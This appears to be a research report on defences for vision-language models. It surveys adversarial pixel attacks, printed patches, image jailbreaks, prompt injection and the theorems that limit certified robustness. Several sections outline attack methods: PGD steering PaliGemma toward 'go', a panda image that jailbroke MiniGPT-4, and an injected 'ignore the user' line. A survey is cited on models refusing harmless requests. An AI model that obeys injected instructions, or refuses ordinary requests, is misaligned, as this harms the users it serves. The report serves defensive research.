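# Can one defence for vision-language systems be scalable, provable and robust to many attacks?

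## Three demands on a defence, and the attacks it must face

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and returns text or, inside a robot or a computer-use agent, actions. Developers use such models to answer questions about photographs, interpret charts, process camera feeds and operate desktop software. In 2014 researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could control the output of an image classifier. Vision-language models contain the same kind of image-processing network and have the same weakness. A defence is any measure that makes such manipulation harder. Ideally it would be practical for large models, come with a mathematical guarantee, and hold against many kinds of attack. This report examines whether a single defence can meet all three demands.

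### From pixels to words

Most open vision-language models have three parts in sequence. A vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projection, usually a layer or two, converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model, connects the CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna through a two-layer projection.

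*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the image, token and encoder sizes for Google's Gemma 3. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, then averages over neighbouring patches to reduce these to 256 visual tokens. The encoder, a SigLIP-type network, has about 417 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the total in the 4-billion-parameter version. A proof about the encoder alone therefore does not cover most of the network.

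Much of the robustness literature calls CLIP itself a vision-language model. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of a fixed list of captions, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest (Fu, 2026, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*). It does not generate text, and results about CLIP apply only to one component of a larger vision-language system.

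The three-part scheme is also becoming less exact. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that feeds visual tokens from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) class seven of the 18 open-weight models they tested as "deep" or "early" fusion of this kind. In such a model, a guarantee about the encoder's final output would not cover everything the language model receives.

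### Why an image suits an attacker

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an attack on PaliGemma 2 using a picture of a red traffic light and the fixed prompt "should I stop or go?" An attacker who can see the model's weights computes which direction to change each pixel to raise the score of "go" relative to "stop", nudges the pixels that way, trims the total change back to the permitted size, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). At step 4 "stop" still led, 13.13 to 11.81. By step 8 "go" led 13.25 to 9.06, and by step 20 it led 13.69 to 5.56. NVIDIA then made the target "eject", an answer that an application's designers may never have considered.

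Text does not allow this kind of nudging, because a word cannot change by one per cent. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compare the number of possible inputs. In MiniGPT-4, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. There are about $10^{362507}$ such images, but at most $10^{128}$ texts of 32 tokens drawn from a dictionary of 10,000 words. Most of those images are noise, so the count exaggerates the difference. But even if the attacker can change each colour value in a given photograph by at most 16 of its 255 steps, up to about $10^{228000}$ images remain. The gradient probably matters more than the count, since a comparable attack through text took Qi and colleagues about 12 times the computation.

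### Measuring a change

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, as measured by a rule called a norm. For example, in a grey image of four pixels, each with brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, one attacker might add 2 to every pixel and another might add 4 to a single pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, which is 2 for the first attacker and 4 for the second. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2+2^2+2^2}=4$ for the first and $\sqrt{4^2}=4$ for the second. An ℓ∞ budget of 2 therefore permits only the first attack, while an ℓ2 budget of 4 permits both.

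Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions such as 1/255 or 8/255. The choice of norm matters a lot for images of realistic size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shifting all of them by 1/255, a change nobody would see, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, and shifting them by 8/255 gives about 12.2. A guarantee up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 therefore does not cover even the smaller of these ℓ∞ budgets.

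### Scalable, provable, robust

Scalability depends on three things that can vary independently: the size of model the defence can protect, the computation needed for training, and the extra computation for each query, which continues for as long as the model is in service. Model size varies widely, and the Qwen3-VL family alone runs from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Fu sorts defences for CLIP-type models into three families that distribute computation differently. Adversarial training, which means training on images altered to make the model fail, needs heavy computation in advance. Test-time adaptation tunes part of the model's input during use, so every query needs more computation. Training-free methods leave the weights alone and clean up the image or its vector. For robots, the computation per query can determine whether a defence is usable. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe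 in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that when milliseconds count, a safety check that adds delay can make a correct decision useless.

The demand for proof is a demand for certificates. Write $F$ for the model, $x$ for the image, $t$ for the text prompt and $P$ for a property of the output, such as "the answer is *stop*". A certificate for $x$ is a proof that

$$P\big(F(x+\delta,\,t)\big)\ \text{holds for every change } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

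The proof covers every change to the input of size up to ε, including changes from attacks not yet invented, however much knowledge and computing power the attacker has. The certified radius of an input is the largest ε for which the proof holds. Some certificates, including those from randomized smoothing, hold only with a chosen confidence. Randomized smoothing answers by majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. Each certificate covers only one input, one property and one way of measuring change.

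Empirical robustness measures how well a model performs under the attacks that have been tried, so the figure can change when someone tries better ones. Zhang and colleagues attacked models on questions that each had answered correctly beforehand. For the seven deep-fusion models, at least one of three standard attacks succeeded on about half of these questions on average. The researchers then examined where these attacks fell short and added two better ones, which raised the average to 75.6 per cent for the same models.

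Certificates give a lower bound on the true share of inputs that resist every change within a budget, and attacks give an upper bound. Where certificates are probabilistic, the lower bound holds only with the stated confidence. A wide gap between the bounds may come from weak attacks or from a weak method of proof, and the bounds alone are not enough to tell which.

Even a defence that meets these demands is of little use if it ruins clean performance, the model's performance on inputs that nobody has attacked. A model that gives the same answer to every image can be certified as robust to any change in the image, but it is useless. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, lists the milder form of this failure, refusing harmless requests, among the open problems of current defences.

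### The kinds of attack

The classic attack makes small changes to an image's pixels, as in the traffic light example above. A budget describes these changes exactly. In the comparison that Fu reports, an ℓ∞ change of only 1/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on photographs of pets from 87.4 to 1.0 per cent.

With a printed patch, the attacker controls only part of the scene but can change that part at will. NVIDIA optimised a white square in the traffic picture to stand in for a sticker. The resulting patches were brittle because their success depended on exact placement, lighting and camera noise. An attacker can make them sturdier by randomly moving, rotating and brightening the image during the optimisation. The same method applies to a banner advertisement in a screenshot that a computer-use agent processes. A screenshot has no shadows or camera noise, so brittleness is probably less of an obstacle.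 Proofs against patches remain possible if "small" is defined by a limit on the patch's area instead of a per-pixel budget, which does not describe a patch.

An attacker can get a model to repeat a wrong figure by writing it across a chart, which needs no optimisation. Zhang and colleagues define the pixel attacks in their audit by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but they have to define this text attack by a list of permitted strings and positions, because no norm captures it. Newer models often read such text without repeating it as their answer. An edit can also change the pixels a lot and still look ordinary to a person. When the researchers had an image editor blend the wrong answer into the picture as if it belonged there, the answers to a further 20.6 per cent of the questions flipped in the deep-fusion group.

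An image jailbreak makes a model produce content that it was trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues started from a photograph of a panda and ran 5,000 rounds of PGD to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. With the altered panda in front of the prompt, the model also complied with other kinds of harmful requests, including one for instructions for murder. One version of the attack kept its changes to the image within 16/255, while another started from random noise and had no limit. The second version is a problem for certificates because a jailbreaker supplies the image and doesn't need to keep it close to an innocent original. A certificate around the attacker's own image would prove only that nearby images produce the same harmful answer.

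Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model processes on someone else's behalf. A web page might contain the line "ignore the user and forward the latest e-mail", and an agent working from a screenshot of that page might obey. No budget applies here, for the same reason as with other readable text. Attackers can also encode the instruction in faint pixel changes, to which a budget can apply. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes altered images that made a model call tools such as a calendar while the user's request was innocuous.

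An attacker prepares a transfer attack on one model and uses it on another. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers optimised images against open vision encoders and then used them to get false descriptions from Google's Bard, whose internals they could not see. "Transfer" describes how the attack reaches the target model, and the change to the image may well fit a budget. If it does, a certificate for the target model covers it like any other change.

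### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker cannot. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, distinguish two kinds of black-box attack. The attacker can send many queries and adjust the input based on the replies, or build a substitute model and transfer the attack from it. A grey-box attacker has access to some parts of the model, which is realistic because developers often combine an open encoder with a proprietary language model. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box, and 9 mix several levels.

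An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence in place. An attacker who has all of a model's weights may still fail to do this. In Fu's comparison, a training-free method called COLA, which moves the altered image's vector back towards the vectors of clean captions, raises accuracy on attacked pet photographs from 1.0 to 77.2 per cent. The attack was ten steps of PGD, and the overview does not mention whether the attacker took COLA's correction into account. If not, accuracy could fall a long way under an adaptive attack.

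### What the surveys find missing

Jain and colleagues conclude that current certification methods fit individual perception components, chiefly encoders under bounded changes. Guarantees still largely exclude the fusion of image and text, token-by-token generation and instruction following. This is partly because generated text is harder to certify than a label. A proof for a classifier only has to show that its one label does not change. In generated text, each token depends on the ones before it, so a single early change can redirect the rest, and properties such as "does not help with a crime" have no agreed formal definition.

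The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* argues that most defences for large models lack formal guarantees, mainly because attacks written in natural language are harder to formalise than changes to pixels. It adds that defences weaken when a model takes several kinds of input, since the attacker can choose the least protected channel. Strengthening one channel may even make matters worse. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites work on multi-sensor systems in which adversarial training on one channel reduced robustness on others. For robots, Li and colleagues list certified robustness over whole trajectories as an open problem, since one misperception can affect a long series of actions.

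These judgments may not reflect the newest proofs, because Jain and colleagues wrote mainly about attacks and left out work without peer review. Researchers have tried to widen what a certificate covers. *Safety in Embodied AI* credits a method called MMCert with the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the pixel norm with changes described in words, and computes the interval over which a prediction stays the same. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to perturbations of different types at once. This work suggests that certification can extend beyond the encoder, but it does not yet provide a proof about the free-form answers of a large deployed model.

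### The question and the evidence

Does any current defence protect a complete vision-language model, at the size people deploy, with a proof that covers more than one kind of attack? If none does, what should the operators of such systems rely on? Theorems about accuracy, robustness and model size bear on whether such a defence is possible in principle. Certification experiments show which networks and perturbation radii the proofs now cover. Adversarial training experiments provide evidence on protection without proof, and tests with stronger and more varied attacks check that protection. Reports on deployed products add evidence about attackers who choose their own methods. Finally, there are attempts to build the guarantee into the system around the model, so that it holds even if the model is fooled.

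## What theorems say about accuracy, robustness and model size

Several theorems can seem to show that no robust model can be accurate, or that a robust one must be impossibly large. Proof of either claim would end the search for a defence that is scalable, provable and robust to many attacks. Almost all of these theorems concern classifiers, so they apply to a vision-language model only by analogy or through its vision encoder. Their implications for photographs depend on their assumptions.

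### A task where accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

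The strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a small mean, +η or −η depending on the label. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But with $d$ = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average has mean +0.03 or −0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99 per cent of the time.

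The attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature. But it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. A classifier that uses only their average falls from above 99 per cent accuracy to below 1 per cent. The theorem covers every other classifier too: if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

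$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p$ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack.

The 19 per cent comes from counting cases. Among 10,000 inputs, the strong feature is right for 9,500 and wrong for 500. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy makes 100 errors. Suppose all 100 fall among the 500 inputs where the strong and weak features disagree. The classifier then follows the strong feature in one in five disagreements. When the attacker reverses the weak features of every input, the strong and weak features disagree on the other 9,500 instead. The classifier again follows the strong feature one time in five, so it gets 1,900 of these right. On the original 500, every feature now points to the wrong class, so the classifier gets them all wrong. Any other distribution of the 100 errors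 gives a total below 1,900.

More training data would not resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. A classifier can gain robustness by giving up a little accuracy. If it uses only the strong feature, it scores 95 per cent with or without the attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's own definition. The objection has some force because, with the numbers above, a typical altered input is a few million times more likely to have come from the other class than from its own. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore making the best available guess. By contrast, when an attacker alters a photograph of a cat by 1/255, a person still sees a cat.

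Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when the networks trained on the full datasets. This result is consistent with their theorem, but a fault in the training method could also explain it.

### How far apart real images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue for the second explanation in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). The table gives the smallest distances, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images.

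| Dataset | Twice the usual budget (2ε) | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart. In all four collections, even the closest pairs are further apart than that.

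If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than $r$. It measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. After a change smaller than $r$, it is less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still picks the right class. The theorem does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because normally distributed noise can take any value and so makes the classes overlap.

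Classifiers trained in practice fall far short of this. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 93.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and zero under ten steps of PGD. Adversarial training gave 83.5 per cent on clean images and 43.5 per cent under attack. Its accuracy under attack was 50 points higher on the training images than on the test images, so the network was robust mainly on images it had already seen. The best combination they tried added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to TRADES, a robust training method. It reached 84.7 per cent on clean images and 52.3 per cent under attack.

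The rebuttal has limits too. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues measured finite samples and acknowledge that the full distributions may lie closer together. They also assume that each image has one correct label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) cites a re-annotation of CIFAR-10 in which people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the images. When the correct label is uncertain, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, which also limit certified accuracy.

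For a vision-language model, separation also depends on the question. Two charts may differ only in a decimal point one pixel wide, which changes the correct answer to "what was the profit?" by a factor of ten. If the point is black on white, the charts are as far apart as possible in ℓ∞ but only about 1.7 apart in ℓ2. So separation between dogs and cats does not establish separation for every question a user might ask. Still, the measurements make it hard to argue that the loss of accuracy in ordinary image classification is unavoidable.

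### Robustness to one attack against robustness to another

A defence could withstand small pixel changes and still fail against other attacks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used the task of Tsipras and colleagues to show that robustness to one attack can conflict unavoidably with robustness to another. They added an attacker with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the changes to all features. A budget of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. The earlier ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least one half, which is the error of a classifier that always answers "+1".

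The reason is that the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of an input from the positive class, and the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of an input from the negative class. The two altered inputs then follow exactly the same distribution, so whatever the classifier answers, it is wrong about one of them.

Robustness to pixel noise conflicts in a similar way with robustness to small shifts or rotations. Suppose the features form a grid, as pixels do. An attacker who can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all these positions is immune to the shift, but it discards the one feature that resists ℓ∞ noise. As the number $N$ of positions grows, the lower bound on the average error approaches one half, and the gap between them is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

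Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several attacks at once, using the most damaging attack for each image. When tested against all of those attacks, these networks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against one attack. The network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST did worst. It seemed robust until the researchers used attacks that need no gradients, which cut its accuracy to 52 per cent. Training had made the gradients uninformative without removing the weakness, a failure known as gradient masking.

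An attacker can also mix methods, for example by combining a smaller rotation with weaker noise. For certain linear classifiers on the artificial task, Tramèr and Boneh prove that this attacker does more damage than one who must choose a single method at full strength. A defence that withstands every attack on a list may therefore fail against a mixture of two.

They caution that distributions this simple may not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The proof depends on permitted changes that turn inputs from two classes into the same input. If no permitted changes can do that, a classifier that resists all of them exists, as in the argument from separation. People recognise objects despite slight noise, a slight rotation or both, so these changes probably seldom make images from two natural classes identical. But a sticker that covers a traffic light makes red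 and green look the same, and no defence can then recover the colour from that image alone.

### How many parameters robustness needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may have to be very large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. A small constant means that small changes to the input have small effects. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each. Their law then requires, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the closeness of the fit,

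$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A model can fit $n$ examples with about $n$ parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt d$, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with image size requires about $nd$ parameters.

The law has three assumptions. The model's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, whose values must not be enormous. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data closely enough to memorise part of that noise. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional normal distributions and spheres have this property.

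The proof starts with a function of Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry the function is nearly constant, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary. The probability that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. So probably none of them fits unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this condition gives the law. The bound is close to the best possible, because a function that stores every training image and places a smooth bump around it needs only $n(d+1)$ parameters.

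Bubeck and Sellke estimate how many parameters a network needs to be robust on ImageNet, but call the estimate highly speculative. The dataset has about 14 million images of some 200,000 values each. Because natural images fill only a small part of pixel space, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller. This gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained robustly on ImageNet by then had between 100 million and 1 billion. The result depends heavily on the effective dimension. They also cite a published estimate of about 40 for the dimension, which would give only 560 million parameters (14 million times 40), and networks of that size already existed. They warn that such estimates of the dimension may be too low for this purpose.

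A later paper, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), drops the original law's condition on the inputs, which is hard to check for photographs. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives the resulting bound as order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. Whether the bound includes $d$, the dimension of the image, therefore depends on how images are distributed. The 2026 paper also extends the original law to functions that output a vector, as a vision encoder does, provided training minimises the squared error against noisy target vectors.

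A classifier's Lipschitz constant can be a misleading measure of robustness, because multiplying all its scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, it again finds that a close fit with a large average distance requires on the order of $nd$ parameters. This version suits transformers, the networks behind most language models, somewhat better, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general. In small experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew as the networks became wider.

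Under the law, size is necessary for robustness but not guaranteed to be sufficient. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that random features, a simple type of model, are not robust however many parameters they have. The law's conclusion does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. The law also concerns the fit to training images, whereas users need robustness on new ones.

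Robustness on new images may require a far larger network than robustness on training images, according to *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022). When classes are well separated, a robust classifier exists, and the paper studies how large a network must be to represent it. About $nd$ weights are enough to classify $n$ training images of dimension $d$ robustly. For new images, some separated distributions require a network whose size grows exponentially with $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the classes and the attacker can make only tiny changes. If the images lie on a surface of only $k$ dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with $k$ instead. The theorem does not fix the constant in the exponent, so the size could vary widely. For $k$ = 40, $e^k$ is about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, more weights than any existing model has, while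 $e^{k/2}$ is about 500 million. This is a worst-case result, and real photographs may well be easier. Yang and colleagues built demonstration networks that were both accurate and robust on some of their datasets.

Large models may thus be necessary for robustness but also make it harder to prove. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that for some networks, any method that always determines whether a property holds takes time exponential in the number of units. Methods that scale must therefore sometimes leave the question undecided.

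### What a filter cannot detect

Many operators leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on this approach for language models. Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message quickly, but recovering the message takes a long, fixed amount of sequential computation. Cryptographers have a well-known candidate, but its security is unproven.

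Ball and colleagues show that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, one can construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful instructions are hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve and the filter does not. The theorem does not rule out a filter as slow as the model, but running one would take about as much computation as running the model, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

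A related theorem about output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies where harm is difficult to recognise from the text, as in a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. An output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which filters outside the model fail. They conclude, more broadly, that such filters cannot make a model safe. They concede that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses which once looked contrived have led to real losses, including the theft of more than 60 million dollars through Ethereum contracts in 2016. The proofs leave open whether a given commercial model has an effective filter. The theorems are about text, but images would probably give an attacker more room, since harmless photographs vary in far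 more ways than short prompts do. The result does not cover filters that can inspect the model's weights and internal computations. It also does not cover a rule that prevents a model from sending e-mail at all, since that rule does not depend on recognising a harmful prompt.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot have three properties together: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every resulting output is safe. For example, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 are safe. The rewriter leaves 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not one of the safe prompts.

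This failure is mild on its own, because the prompt at 0.5 lies exactly on the threshold. A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through, but only if harmfulness rises steeply enough near the threshold compared with how far the rewriter can reduce it. A filter that blocks some prompts avoids the problem, because a block is an abrupt change. Bhatt and colleagues say their result does not cover blocking prompts, filtering outputs, safety training or changes to the model's design.

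### Do these results rule out meeting all three demands?

The theorems about accuracy, robustness, model size and verification do not share assumptions, so they cannot be combined into one proof that a scalable, provable defence against many attacks is impossible. Robustness reduces accuracy, or one kind of robustness excludes another, when permitted changes make different classes indistinguishable, which the separation measurements suggest is rare for ordinary pixel budgets. The law of robustness sets a minimum model size, and the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, already exceeds even the high estimate for ImageNet. This comparison shows only that such sizes are feasible, because most of those parameters process language and the model's training data are not ImageNet. The hardness results for verification apply to the worst networks, and developers can choose networks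 that are easier to verify.

A simple classifier meets all three demands in a limited sense. It stores labelled images and gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour. Let $a$ be the ℓ2 distance to the nearest stored image and $b$ the distance to the nearest one with a different label. No ℓ2 change smaller than $(b-a)/2$ can alter the answer, because it can raise $a$ and lower $b$ only by less than that amount each. The same proof covers ℓ1 changes of that size and much smaller ℓ∞ changes, and the search remains practical for millions of images. However, the classifier is inaccurate, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to include clean performance and specify how much of it a useful model needs.

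No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to address scalability, provability and robustness to many attacks together. The trilemma of Bhatt and colleagues concerns three other properties, as does *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues that no method of verifying alignment can be fast, always correct and always able to give an answer. That argument relies on worst cases and on a standard conjecture about computational complexity. It does not rule out a certificate method that sometimes gives no answer.

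*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) addresses robustness to many attacks more directly. It proves that no robustness guarantee can hold over an unrestricted family of changes. This is nearly true by definition, because a guarantee for the whole family is false if the family includes a change that makes the system fail. Some changes should also change the system's answer, such as replacing a photograph of a red light with one of a green light. A provable defence against many attacks therefore needs a stated set of changes that leave the correct answer the same.

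## Certificates computed from the network itself

Given a set of permitted changes to the input, a program can try to work out from a network's weights every output those changes could produce. If every output has the required property, this proves a certificate. Researchers have mostly developed these methods for image classifiers, and the methods only work on networks far smaller or far more restricted than a vision-language model. Masking defences against patches are the main exception, because their proofs do not depend on the weights.

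### Exact verification

Many image classifiers consist of layers of neurons that each compute a weighted sum and then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero ($\operatorname{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$). A neuron is on if it passes its sum along unchanged and off if it outputs zero. If the set of neurons that are on is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any permitted input changes the answer. But changing the image may switch neurons on or off. If 300 neurons could each be on or off, there are $2^{300}$ patterns to consider, or about $10^{90}$.

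A fast method that decides robustness exactly for every ReLU network is unlikely to exist, because such a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the condition "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron $\operatorname{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron for each condition. To rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5, it also computes $x-\operatorname{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. Some input makes all these values zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This puzzle, 3-SAT, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. A proposed counterexample to a network's robustness is also quick to check, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

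Particular cases can still be easy. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables, whose design draws on a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. Three verification tools solved all 100. The competition also included 186 checks on ACAS Xu, a family of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These checks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check.

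### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation avoids the search through patterns by recording only the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a pixel with value $x$ lies between $x-\varepsilon$ and $x+\varepsilon$. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the method uses the lowest input wherever the weight is positive and the highest wherever it is negative. It does the reverse to find the highest value. If $x_1$ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and $x_2$ in [0.1, 0.3], then $2x_1-x_2$ lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends and passes the results to the next layer. If the lowest score for "stop" at the last layer is above the highest score for "go", no permitted change can turn "stop" into "go". The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

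The bounds are always valid, but they can be very loose. Suppose two neurons both copy a value $x$ in [0.4, 0.6], and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4] = [−0.2, 0.2] because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently.

The interval bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. For example, suppose a layer turns the pair $(a,b)$ into $\big(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\big)$. Applying it twice returns the original pair, yet each application widens the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt2$. After 20 such layers the output equals the input, but the computed bounds are 1,024 times too wide.

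### Tighter bounds and the relaxation barrier

A verifier can get tighter bounds by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. In the subtraction example, it then computes $x-x=0$, which is exact. The bounds become loose again when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. If $x$ ranges over [−1, 1] and both neurons compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$ before the subtraction, the true result is always 0. However, the verifier replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with the triangle between that graph and the straight line joining its ends, which allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at $x=0$. Since the verifier relaxes each neuron separately, it has to allow one neuron to output 0.5 while the other outputs 0, and it reports [−0.5, 0.5]. Plain intervals would give [−1, 1].

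Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much of the looseness comes from the triangles themselves and how much from the shortcuts that fast verifiers use to combine them. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images, which gives the best bounds the approach can offer. The gap between what verifiers could prove and what PGD attacks could break hardly narrowed, so better algorithms for the same relaxation would not help much.

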